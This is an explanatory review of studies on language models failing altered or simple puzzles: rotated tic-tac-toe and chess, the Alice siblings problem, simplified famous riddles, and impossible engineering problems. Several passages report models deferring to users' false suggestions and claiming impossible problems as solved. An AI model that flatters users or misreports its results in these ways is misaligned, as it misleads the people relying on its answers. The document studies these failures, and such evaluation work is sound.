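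A commenter on Gelman's *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025) objected that developers train assistants to be helpful, so they play along with trick questions, and that a model asked directly whether the rotated game is isomorphic to the original would answer correctly. Gelman replied that playing along was exactly what Smith had demonstrated. Both points can be right, because a model may give a wrong reply either because it misses the symmetry or because it avoids contradicting the user. The symmetry appeared in GPT-5's transcript, which makes the second explanation more likely in that case.

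Other tests have measured how much a user's false suggestion affects models' answers. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes adding a wrong answer to each problem, presented as the user's opinion. Average performance fell by a relative 34% when the wrong answer was supported by another model's real incorrect solution, and by 11% and 7% with two other kinds of justification. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a structural engineering test, models received a student's correct solution with a question insisting that it was wrong. Accuracy ranged from 46.5% for GLM-5.3-Flash to 98.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, though the low scores include some problems that the model could not solve anyway. Smith's hints were milder, but with such a wide spread among current models, his conversation could easily rank them by their willingness to disagree.

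### What other people got

Readers of Gelman's blog tried both puzzles on whatever models they had. The table lists most of the replies they reported.

| Date | Model and setting | Puzzle | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | ChatGPT, told to be concise | Tic-tac-toe | Identical either way, though a right turn might feel more intuitive |
| Feb 2025 | o3-mini, after a game with numbered squares | Tic-tac-toe | A different game, until the reader led it through the winning lines |
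| Feb 2025 | o3-mini, with the reader's style instructions | Tic-tac-toe | Same game by symmetry, but might confuse newcomers |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, concise | Tic-tac-toe | Same game, no harder for experts |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 with reasoning | Tic-tac-toe | The turned empty board looks exactly the same |
| Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Tic-tac-toe | Exactly the same game |
| Aug 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tic-tac-toe | Mock praise for a revolutionary invention |
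| Jan 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Tic-tac-toe | Identical if the board turns once before play |
| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Chess | Spotted the problem immediately |
| Jan 2026 | Gemini 3, default fast mode | Chess | Failed |
| Jan 2026 | Gemini 3, reasoning mode | Chess | Corrected the fast mode's mistake |
| Jan 2026 | DeepSeek | Chess | An exciting variant |

The two Gemini 3 rows are weak evidence that reasoning modes succeed where fast modes fail, because the reader seems to have asked the reasoning mode to repeat the exercise in the same conversation. The failed answer was therefore available to it, and the request could have served as a hint. The other results don't fit the pattern well either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the symmetry without a reasoning mode, and o1, a reasoning model, failed both puzzles.

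DeepSeek's reply on chess had other errors besides its misplaced enthusiasm. It placed the renamed bishops on the b- and g-files, then in the next sentence on c1 and f1, and concluded that both kinds of piece would develop more slowly than usual. It correctly said that players would have to keep translating between a piece's name and its move.

### Why these replies do not isolate sampling

o3-mini comes closest to mixed answers, because two readers tried it on the same puzzle at about the same time and got different results. The first had already played a game in which o3-mini numbered the squares, and turning a numbered board does move the numbers. The second used standing instructions on style, such as asking clarifying questions. Either difference could have changed the probabilities before any random draw took place.

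The GPT-5 replies differ in similar ways. One commenter suspected that Smith had got the weaker version that ChatGPT used by default. The commenter's own successful attempt used reasoning mode, which ran for 27 seconds, and a prompt specifying that "the whole board" would turn. The Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rows come from a single message describing a game "just like the ordinary" one except for the rotation, which nearly gives away the answer.

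The replies within one conversation are not separate runs either. A commenter noticed that nonsense in a conversation tended to be followed by more, and that starting a new conversation gave better answers. Smith's whole exchange with GPT-5 therefore counts as one run. If it was a failure, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 0% to 79%. The comments cannot narrow that range, because people choose which replies to post, and readers find a surprising success more interesting than another failure.

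The results also depend on how the replies are marked. Gelman did not count Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reply as fully correct, because it called the choice of direction "purely aesthetic" when the turn makes no aesthetic difference. That is strict but correct. If a reply passes just by stating that the strategy is unchanged, Smith's GPT-5 transcript passes. If one false remark about the players is enough to fail, several of the better replies in the table fail too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply would be hard to mark under either rule, because it ironically described generations of masters having to unlearn everything, then noted that the corner opening was unchanged.

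One reader praised Gemini 3 Pro's reply for distinguishing a single rotation from a rotation after every move, but the reply was wrong that rotating the board after every move would make the complexity explode. If the marks rotate with the board, the proof above applies to each rotation, and the strategy stays the same. Players might lose track of their marks, which is a real but separate difficulty.

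### The nearest counted evidence

No one seems to have run Smith's conversation again on 2026 models and published a count of successes and failures. Several studies are related, but none tests whether a model recognises a rotated empty board as the same game. *TTT-Bench* (2025) uses new games in the style of tic-tac-toe, *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reverses the winning rule so that three in a row loses, and *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) replaces X and O with other characters.

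The closest test of rotation with counted results uses chess. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models of late 2025 to evaluate 500 positions without pawns and the same positions turned by 180 degrees. Pawns move in only one direction, so without them the half turn leaves a position's value unchanged. About half of the original positions also had castling rights, and for those the researchers relied on a chess program to confirm that the values were nearly equal. They counted a pair as consistent if the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns, the value of three pawns. The best model was consistent on 10.6% of pairs and the worst on 1.6%. Many replies rejected the turned positions as illegal, and 818 of them falsely said that one side had more than one king.

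Those models failed to read a rotated board from a line of text. GPT-5 had no position to read and could state the symmetry in general terms, so the chess result does not explain its error. The result also doesn't measure variation between runs, because Hu and colleagues evaluated each position once, at temperature zero. Five of the six models ran without reasoning. Still, run-to-run variation is unlikely to account for much of the failure. GPT-5.1 was consistent on 97.4% of pairs when the same position was given in both chess notation and plain English, but on only 2.8% of the rotated pairs. The two tests used different positions, however, and the rotated ones were stranger. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found decent play in positions like those common in training data and brittle play elsewhere, with a gap that widened when the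 models reasoned.

### Smith's conclusion and Gelman's

Smith's article on GPT-5 concludes that language models are not intelligent in any meaningful sense. The transcript supports the narrower claim that GPT-5 could give a correct argument and then, in the same reply and the same confident tone, draw a conclusion that did not fit it. That is still a fair criticism of a product that OpenAI's chief executive had compared to a PhD-level expert. A user who didn't already know the answer would have had trouble telling the two parts apart. Smith had argued in January that people who know the answer don't need a chatbot and people who don't know it can't trust one. Gelman pointed out that many experts fall in between, because they don't know the answer but can test a proposed one, for instance by running code.

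Some commenters complained that Smith had contrived the puzzle to make chatbots fail. Another commenter rightly replied that this is a legitimate way to look for weaknesses. But such an example cannot show how often chatbots fail on ordinary questions, and Smith's general conclusion depends on that figure or something like it.

Gelman's *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026) compares the failed replies to the work of a student who fills an exam essay with plausible phrases without attending to the question. An intelligent student can do this, so on this view the lapse reveals little about what the student could do with more effort. The title refers to a cycle in which a company claims that its AI can do something it can't, a critic publishes a counterexample, and a year later newer models can do it. The successes of January 2026 fit this account. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already given a nearly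 perfect reply in February 2025, within weeks of Smith's first test, so some of the apparent progress may be a difference between models that was there from the start.

A published puzzle also loses value as a test, because a correct reply may be recalled rather than worked out. One of the January 2026 commenters noted that everyone in the discussion had found the exercise on the internet, so a chatbot could have had access to it too, through training or a web search. By then Smith's explanation had been online for a year, and Gelman's blog had repeated it. Publication does not guarantee a correct answer, as DeepSeek's failure on the chess puzzle shows. The journalist Kelsey Piper avoided the problem by keeping a puzzle secret. According to *Question the Premise* (2025), she showed models a complicated chess position and asked for mate in one where none existed, and she revealed the test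 only after OpenAI's o4-mini-high had passed it.

### A test that would settle the matter

A useful repeat would fix the model version and reasoning level, switch off memory and web search, and send the same messages in the same order regardless of the replies. One script would use Smith's August wording, and the other would use a neutral question about whether turning an empty tic-tac-toe board by 90 degrees before the first move changes anything for the players. Each script would be run in 100 new conversations at a fast setting and another 100 at a reasoning setting, for a total of 400 conversations per model. If the success rates are near 50%, two groups of 100 must differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

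Researchers should fix the marking rules in advance, mark the claim about strategy separately from the claim about human players, and not tell the markers which model wrote each reply. Checking that the model has understood the set-up would also help. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) did this for a chess variant in which bishops and knights swap starting squares, by asking where the pieces start.

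The test also needs cases with different answers, or a model could pass by always saying that rotation doesn't matter. Turning a chessboard changes how it looks but not the strategy. Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six high, becomes a different game when the grid is turned on its side, because the discs then fall into six columns of seven. Including a few unpublished games of each kind would guard against models recalling the answers from training.

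If a model nearly always failed with Smith's script and nearly always passed with the neutral one, the leading questions would be the main cause. If it nearly always failed with both, the error would be stable. Sampling would be the explanation only if right and wrong answers both appeared regularly among the 100 conversations with the same script and setting.

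## Alice's brothers and sisters: the same puzzle with different numbers

Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? Researchers from the AI laboratory LAION, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany and the University of Bristol put this question to dozens of language models, running each prompt at least 30 times on the main ones. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) reported that most models almost never solved it. The best models nearly always solved it for some values of N and M and nearly always failed for others.

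### The answer and the usual mistake

Suppose Alice has four sisters and one brother. The family then has five girls, so her brother has five sisters. In general, if Alice has M sisters, each of her brothers has M + 1, regardless of how many brothers there are. This assumes that all the children have the same parents.

The usual wrong answer is M. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024, answered M in one published reply to the example above. The reply correctly stated that all of Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, but then concluded that he has as many sisters as she does, which leaves out Alice herself. It also claimed that a double-check of the reasoning had found no mistakes. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, reached M through a different mistake. In a version where Alice had four brothers and one sister, it treated that sister as Alice and so counted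 one sister instead of two.

### How the researchers tested it

Nezhurina and colleagues wrote the puzzle as a template and filled in four pairs of numbers, sometimes naming the sisters first and sometimes the brothers:

| Version | Alice has | Correct answer | Usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 | 4 |
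| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 | 1 |

The correct number changes, but the rule for finding it stays the same, so a model that can apply the rule should do about equally well on all four versions. The researchers also tried to choose numbers that a model could not just add or multiply to get the right answer. Version 3 is the exception, since 4 + 1 gives the correct answer, 5.

The researchers tested each version with three kinds of instruction. One was to solve the problem, another was to think carefully and check the work, and the third was to give only the final number. All three specified an answer format so that a program could mark the replies, and a control without this requirement gave similar results. The temperature was 0.1, close to greedy decoding. The researchers estimated the success rate as the share of correct runs. For some models with low scores, they also read the replies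 marked correct and changed the marks where wrong reasoning had led to the right number by accident.

### Low averages

The table shows each model's average success rate across the four versions and three kinds of instruction, next to its reported score on GSM8K, a widely used set of school-maths problems.

| Model | Alice puzzle | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43% | 95% |
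| GPT-4 | 37% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B | 30% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5% | 93% |
| Mistral Large | 1% | 81% |
| Command R+ | 0% | 71% |

These figures include results from prompts that told the models to give only a number, which might seem unfair. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, leaves those results out of its main averages. Claude 3 Opus then rises to 51% and GPT-4 to 48%, but GPT-4o falls to 59%, so writing out its reasoning apparently didn't help it with this puzzle.

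Many wrong replies sounded certain, so their tone gave users no warning of the error. Cohere's Command R+ called one wrong solution "clear and unambiguous". In other replies it argued that the siblings might identify as non-binary, which is irrelevant to the question. CodeLlama 70B refused to answer on ethical grounds and mentioned a person with Down syndrome who does not appear in the puzzle.

### Large swings between versions

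GPT-4 averaged 48%, but its success rate was close to 0% on version 3 and close to 100% on version 4, with 60 runs of each. The two prompts differ only in whether Alice has four sisters and one brother or four brothers and one sister. Chance cannot explain the gap, because the 95% intervals for 0 and 60 correct answers out of 60 are 0–6% and 94–100%. The same contrast appeared with all three kinds of instruction.

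So GPT-4 was fairly consistently wrong on one version and reliably right on another. A user who tried both might attribute the difference to random sampling, but repeating either prompt would mostly have given the same answer. Majority voting would not have helped with version 3 either, because GPT-4o and GPT-4 answered 4 or 5, and the wrong answer, 4, was clearly more common.

The low temperature probably makes the swings larger than they would be in an ordinary chat. If the correct one-word answer scores 0.3 higher than its only rival, the model gives it 57% of the time at temperature 1 and 95% of the time at temperature 0.1. If new numbers in the puzzle reverse that gap, those rates fall to 43% and 5%. Replies with written reasoning don't follow this arithmetic exactly, and Nezhurina and colleagues report that other settings left the main pattern unchanged. Still, a swing from nearly 100%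 to nearly 0% at temperature 0.1 doesn't have to reflect a large change in the underlying scores.

An average can also overstate a model's ability. Llama 2 70B averaged 30%, but almost all of its correct answers came from version 3, where adding the two numbers gives the right answer. The researchers' manual check should have caught answers that were right only because of this addition when the reply showed its reasoning, but not when the reply was just a number. Llama 3.1 70B, a later model, had a lower average, but its correct answers were less concentrated in a single version.

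To penalise uneven results, a 2025 revision of the study introduced a robustness score. For K versions with success rates p₁ to p_K, it divides each rate by their sum to get shares x₁ to x_K, and then calculates

R = (average success rate) × (−Σ xᵢ log xᵢ) / log K

The second factor is 1 if all the rates are equal and 0 if the model only ever solves one version. A model with rates of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0% therefore scores 0, while a model with 25% on every version scores 0.25, although both average 25%. But a model with rates of 100%, 100%, 0% and 0% also scores 0.25, so the individual rates are more informative than either the average or the score.

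### Are the versions equally difficult?

Nezhurina and colleagues infer from the versions' shared structure that they are equally difficult, but do not report how often people solve them. Their examples suggest that the number of sisters Alice has affected the models' accuracy. GPT-4 solved the version with one sister but not the one with four. In a variant that specifies that Alice is female, GPT-4o was right nearly every time with one or two sisters and much less often with four or six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, solved every version except the one with six sisters.

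One possible reason is that a small family is easy to list. If Alice has one sister, there are only two girls, and it is hard to overlook either. With six sisters, a model is more likely to treat "her sisters" as a group and leave out Alice. This is only a guess, and it can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers added 60 to every number, giving Alice 63 brothers and 66 sisters, for example, most models' averages fell, but scores still varied widely between versions.

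Smaller families may make the puzzle somewhat easier, but a person who understood it would be unlikely to go from always right to always wrong because Alice had four sisters instead of one. These swings in accuracy are therefore good evidence that the models had not reliably learned the rule, but weaker evidence that their answers depended on an arbitrary detail.

### What the control problems rule out

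A model might fail because it misreads the numbers, does not connect "she" with a girl, or cannot add. To check, the researchers kept the opening sentence of the template and changed the question:

| Question | Answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Knowing that sisters share their brothers |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Choosing and doing an addition |
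| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl and adding her |

With 60 runs of each version, most models scored close to 100% on all three questions, and the large swings mostly disappeared. Even Command R+, which scored 0% on the original puzzle, did well. The question about girls is especially informative because it has the same answer as the original puzzle and, in versions 2 and 3, the same opening sentence. Models could say that a family has five girls but often answered that the brother has only four sisters.

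The controls rule out basic problems with reading, grammar and arithmetic for most of the models. The evidence is less clear for NuminaMath-7B, a small model that had just won a competition for solving olympiad-style maths problems. It scored near 0% on the original puzzle and much better on the controls, but its success rate on the question about girls still varied widely with the numbers.

The controls leave out the change of viewpoint. The puzzle describes the family from Alice's position, but the question is about her brother's sisters, who include Alice. Nezhurina and colleagues interpret the failure as a general inability to recognise the same structure in different instances. It also fits a narrower explanation, that the models often failed to count the person whose siblings the puzzle describes.

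Two of the follow-up puzzles don't settle this, because both contain the same trap. In one, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, and Bob has six brothers. Alice therefore has seven brothers, since Bob counts too. The other puzzle replaces siblings with male and female friends, and there Alice has to be counted. Success rates varied widely on both, so the weakness is not limited to one wording. But the puzzles are closely related, and the researchers call this lack of diversity a key limitation.

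### Wording, prompts and the choice of models

Half-siblings would allow other answers to the puzzle, but they cannot explain why GPT-4 gave the ordinary answer for one set of numbers and not for another. Some readers may still regard the question as a trick, because only the word "she" indicates Alice's sex and the children might not share both parents. The version with friends avoids this kind of ambiguity, since everyone mentioned in it is friends with everyone else and has no other friends.

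Adding "Alice is female" raised the average success rates, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B improved on every version. Some of the original failures may therefore have occurred because the models did not reliably use "she" to count Alice among the girls, even though they could do so when asked for the total. Even with the added words, success rates still swung from version to version.

Better prompts are another possible remedy, and Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that such prompts had fixed many reported failures of earlier models. On this puzzle, asking a model to think step by step or to reason like a careful scientist did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked models to check and revise wrong answers, the models readily agreed but usually failed to find the mistake. A model shown solved examples could copy the pattern of adding one without understanding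 why, so the researchers showed models examples with numbers and then asked for the general rule with letters, but this did not work either.

Criticism of the choice of models is fairer. Many of the models in the 2024 study were small, and their near-zero scores are little evidence of what the best systems could do. A model that guessed a whole number up to about ten would be right about 10% of the time. The researchers included the small models partly to compare sizes within a family and partly because developers advertised them with high benchmark scores. The puzzle did expose differences that the benchmarks missed. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 93% on GSM8K but 5% on this puzzle.

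### Did later models learn the puzzle?

The original puzzle has been public since May 2024, so newer models may have been trained on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released a month later and solved nearly all the original versions, including one with Bob in place of Alice. Its success rate dropped sharply on a version with both Alice and Bob, which the researchers had not yet published. They suspected that the original puzzle had leaked into its training data.

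To test whether leakage could produce this pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples made from the original template. Its success rate rose from near 0% to near 100% on most of the original versions but stayed low on the puzzle with Alice and Bob. This shows that a model can learn one template without learning to solve a similar puzzle, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's model did so. Claude 3 Opus, released before the original puzzle became public, also did much worse on the puzzle with Alice and Bob than on the original. That puzzle may simply have been harder for Claude models, and a month is a short time for a published puzzle to get into the training data of a finished model.

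GPT-4o's results varied by 67 percentage points on the Alice puzzle but by only about 7 on GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test by Mirzadeh and colleagues that turns GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that this difference reflects leakage, meaning that models had already seen many GSM8K-style problems. Averaging also reduces the spread on GSM-Symbolic, which compares average scores on sets of 100 problems, so gains on some problems offset losses on others. If the success rate on each problem varied independently with a standard deviation of 40 points, the average of 100 would have a standard deviation of only 4. The smaller spread therefore does not show that GPT-4o was steady on each problem.

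Changes other than new numbers can also cause trouble. In *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how models responded to changes such as replacing nouns that had no bearing on the answer. They concluded that the models relied heavily on superficial cues.

### Reasoning models and the puzzle today

Because of the leakage risk, the researchers tested reasoning models mainly on three less exposed puzzles. One was the puzzle about friends. Another asked how many cousins Alice has and required several subtractions. The third described two circles of colleagues connected by a woman named Matilda and asked how many female colleagues she has. On average across the three puzzles, the larger open reasoning models mostly scored 30% to 60%, while the largest conventional models scored below 20%.

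DeepSeek-R1, a leading open reasoning model of early 2025, still showed these swings. It solved the friends puzzle almost every time when Alice had one female friend and about 20% of the time when she had six. It averaged 59% on the puzzle, compared with 97% on a standard set of competition maths problems. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 94% on the competition problems and 0.3% on the friends puzzle.

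OpenAI's o1-preview was the main exception. It solved all six versions of the cousins puzzle nearly every time, so a model from September 2024 could do the task. It was less consistent on the colleagues puzzle, solving one version less than 60% of the time and another more than 80% of the time. On the same two versions, the later o3-mini scored above 90% on one and below 10% on the other. The main text of the journal article describes both models as showing only weak swings, which is hard to reconcile with the o3-mini figures in its appendix.

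Only one number changes between versions of the colleagues puzzle, so word order can't explain the different results. But the versions may again differ in difficulty. Alice has M female colleagues in total, including Matilda. If M is 1, that colleague has to be Matilda, but if M is 6, it is easy to count Matilda as a seventh by mistake. Both o1-preview and o3-mini did well when M was 1 and worse when it was 6.

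The researchers' claims became more cautious over time. The original paper's full title included the phrase "complete reasoning breakdown". Forschungszentrum Jülich publicised the results in *AI study reveals dramatic LLMs reasoning breakdown* (2024), and that year The Decoder, an AI news site, reported "serious flaws in the logical thinking" of modern models. The journal title refers to "generalization deficits", which fits the evidence better because the same models sometimes gave fully correct explanations and handled the controls well.

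The newest models in the January 2026 article are small open models from the first half of 2025, and its newest OpenAI model is o3-mini, from January 2025. The study therefore provides good evidence about models from 2023 to mid-2025, but almost none about those in use at the end of 2026. We also couldn't conclude much from a current chatbot's correct answer to the original puzzle, because the chatbot could be recalling it, as with rotated tic-tac-toe. A fair update would need unpublished puzzles with different structures, many sets of numbers for each, and enough runs to report results for every version separately.

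## Famous riddles with the difficulty removed

The Alice puzzle keeps its structure when the numbers change. Another kind of test takes a famous puzzle and changes a few words so that the answer becomes obvious. A model that can solve the original should solve the new version more easily. If it still gives the famous answer, it is probably responding to the new version's resemblance to the original rather than to the question itself.

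In one well-known riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy who was in a car accident with his father, because the boy is the surgeon's son. The solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, describes a version in which the surgeon is explicitly the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother.

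### The chameleon puzzle

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) calls such simplified versions "unpuzzles". One of its examples starts from a puzzle about 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become the same colour, but proving it takes some ingenuity. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If every chameleon were maroon, there would be no purple or yellow ones, and the difference between those two counts would be 0. Steps of 3 can reach 0 only from a multiple of 3, and the same goes for the other colours. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a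 multiple of 3.

The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon.

OpenAI's o1 answered "yes" to the unpuzzle, but its reasoning was flawed. It worked through a version of the old proof, found that this did not rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was possible. The proof can only rule outcomes out, so the conclusion does not follow, and o1 never mentioned pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, also reused the proof but answered "no" because it gave the remainder of 47 divided by 3 as 1 instead of 2. With the right remainder, its argument would not have ruled out an all-maroon island.

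### Ninety-seven unpuzzles

Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles from the internet and wrote an unpuzzle for each by hand. They gave both versions to ten models, and four people marked the answers. Every model did worse on the unpuzzles. The gap ranged from 13 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The markers also searched the replies of eight models for material from the original puzzle. They found it in 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97 replies and in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Some of these replies still reached the right answer, as o1's did on the chameleons, so accuracy alone understates how often the models reused old solutions. Between 14 and 40 replies per model gave a wrong answer along with nearly the whole original solution.

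In one of the original puzzles, four people with supplies have to cross a river in a boat that holds 100 kg. The unpuzzle raises the limit to 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that the load was 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit, but then planned five crossings because the boat could carry only 300 kg. In another unpuzzle, two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left, and the question is how many ducks there are. o1 gave the answer to the original riddle, three, and explained that the chicken was really a duck nicknamed "Chicken".

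To test whether the low scores might only mean that the unpuzzles are harder for models than they look, the researchers reworded 64 of them, keeping the logic but removing the resemblance to the famous puzzles. The reworded chameleon problem has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two clubs meet, both switch to the third. In the table, the first two columns of scores cover all 97 puzzles and the last two cover these 64.

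| Model | Original | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle (64) | Reworded (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 34% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 38% | 53% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 48% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 87% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88% | 60% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 88% | 74% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better on the reworded versions, by 5 to 19 points. Malek and colleagues take this as evidence that the models failed at least partly because they had memorised the originals. But they selected the unpuzzles for fooling models and the reworded versions for being solvable by them. They told the writers of unpuzzles to check that large models still gave the original solution, and to try again if not. For the rewording, they had o1 or a Gemini Flash model rewrite each unpuzzle and then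 solve its own text, and they discarded the text if the model failed. This selection would produce a gap even if wording made no difference, and we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement it explains. The pieces of old solutions in the replies are better evidence of recall.

Because of this selection, the scores are also weak evidence of how often models fail on simplified riddles in general. Familiar wording can't be the whole problem, because the models in the table still missed 20% to 50% of the reworded versions, whose answers should have been obvious. The gap was already closing for the strongest model, o3, which solved 73% of the originals and 75% of the unpuzzles on the smaller set.

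### Phantom Recall

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. They use "phantom recall" to mean a confident reply that repeats a memorised solution, or the reasoning behind it, after the puzzle has changed. *PHANTOM RECALL* reports near-perfect accuracy on the originals, but on the altered versions the best of the 11 models, o3, was right only 60% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. The five small open models scored between 22% and 50%, and the best of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, did better than GPT-4o.

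In one classic puzzle, a condemned man must choose between three deadly rooms. The safest is the room with lions that have not eaten for three years, because they must be dead. In the altered version, the lions have not eaten for three days. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models all still chose the lions and gave the false explanation that three days without food would leave them dead or too weak to be dangerous.

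To find where the reasoning went wrong, the researchers split 50 written solutions by the open models into steps and judged each step's premise and conclusion separately. About half the steps were sound. Between 25% and 35% reached a wrong conclusion, and most of the rest only restated something. The most common faulty premises were true but too weak to support the conclusion, followed by assumptions that the puzzle did not justify. GPT-4o classified the steps for the wider analysis and agreed with human markers 71% of the time, so small differences between the types of error mean little.

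Better instructions helped somewhat. The researchers' prompt told models to read the puzzle twice, solve it step by step and check the answer against the question. It also banned memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations, and let models reply that the puzzle could not be solved because something was missing. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points for the open models and by about 10% for the closed ones. Qwen, still the best of the open models, reached 56%, so telling a model not to use a memorised solution evidently does not stop it from doing so.

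### Are the errors stable?

Neither study can show whether a model that fails an altered puzzle would fail it again. Malek and colleagues graded one answer per puzzle, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which hides any other answers sampling might have produced. One result in the second study suggests instability. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 altered puzzles that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed, but it failed 25 that the older model solved. With so many reversals, success on a single puzzle must have depended on chance or on incidental differences between the models.

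In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did use repeated runs, giving nine models 30 riddles and 30 altered versions ten times each, at temperature 1 and without extended reasoning. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. Average accuracy fell from 85% on the riddles to 51% on the altered versions. The averages don't show whether the models failed the same riddles every time, so they don't settle the question either.

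For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and made a second version of each by adding a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not change the correct answer. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times at temperature zero. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not detectably reduce the passage's effect.

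Models that reason by default lost 11 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 14, a difference that could easily be chance. But the two groups differed in how often their answers changed. Akimitsu gave a score of 1 when all five runs produced the same answer and subtracted 0.2 for each change of answer. The misleading passage lowered this score by 0.015 for models that reason by default and raised it by about 0.017 for models with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that the passage makes a reasoning model change its answer between runs, while a model without reasoning repeats one wrong answer.

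These effects are tiny. A drop of 0.015 means one extra change of answer in about 13 sets of five runs, and a rise of 0.017 means one fewer in about 12. Only five of the models had no reasoning mode. The average score across all conditions was about 0.87, or roughly two changes for every three sets of five, so some answers varied with or without the passage. The temperature setting may also have contributed, since any reasoning model that did not apply the requested temperature of zero would have kept sampling and alternated between two answers that the passage had made closer in probability.

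### Impossible engineering problems

The best recent evidence comes from *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026), which tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other had a changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible. For example, in one valid problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The load lifts the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, and a gauge reading confirms this. In the flawed version, the gauge shows the end 2.84 mm lower instead. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not mention that a problem might be flawed.

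Unlike the riddles, these problems were new and difficult, but the models again had to notice that a small change had altered the right response. In the first round, Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol each rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Sonnet 5 rejected three. Some models gave different answers when the test was repeated. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three runs, so its verdict changed on at least six problems. Sonnet 5.5 was more consistent, rejecting 28, 29 and 28.

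Yang and Wang also used 21 of the pairs to test whether newer versions of a model reject more flawed problems than older ones. In the first round, Opus 5 rejected 15 flawed problems that Opus 4.8 missed, and the reverse happened once. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 18 that Sonnet 5 missed, and the reverse never happened. When they repeated the comparison about a day later, only the Sonnet gap held, and the evidence for it was weaker because a usage limit cut Sonnet 5's run short. Sonnet 5.5 led 9 to 0 on the ten pairs available, but both models had replied on only seven of those.

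The Opus gap shrank to 2 to 0, mainly because Opus 5 now rejected only 12 of the 30 flawed problems. The prompts, the software and the model's reported name had not changed. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind that name or whether Opus 5 varies more than three runs had shown.

Chance variation between samples is unlikely to explain the run with 12 rejections. Opus 5 averaged 26 rejections in its first three runs. If each problem had a fixed success rate and the runs were independent, the standard deviation of the count would be at most about 1.9, and a run with 12 would almost never occur. Even if the true average were 22.5, the mean of all four runs, 12 would be more than four standard deviations below it. The replies in that run were probably all affected by something the researchers could not see, such as a change to the model or to the way the company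 was running it. Anyone who had tested Opus 5 only on the first day, even three times, would have badly overestimated its performance on the next.

### Recall, repair or ambiguity

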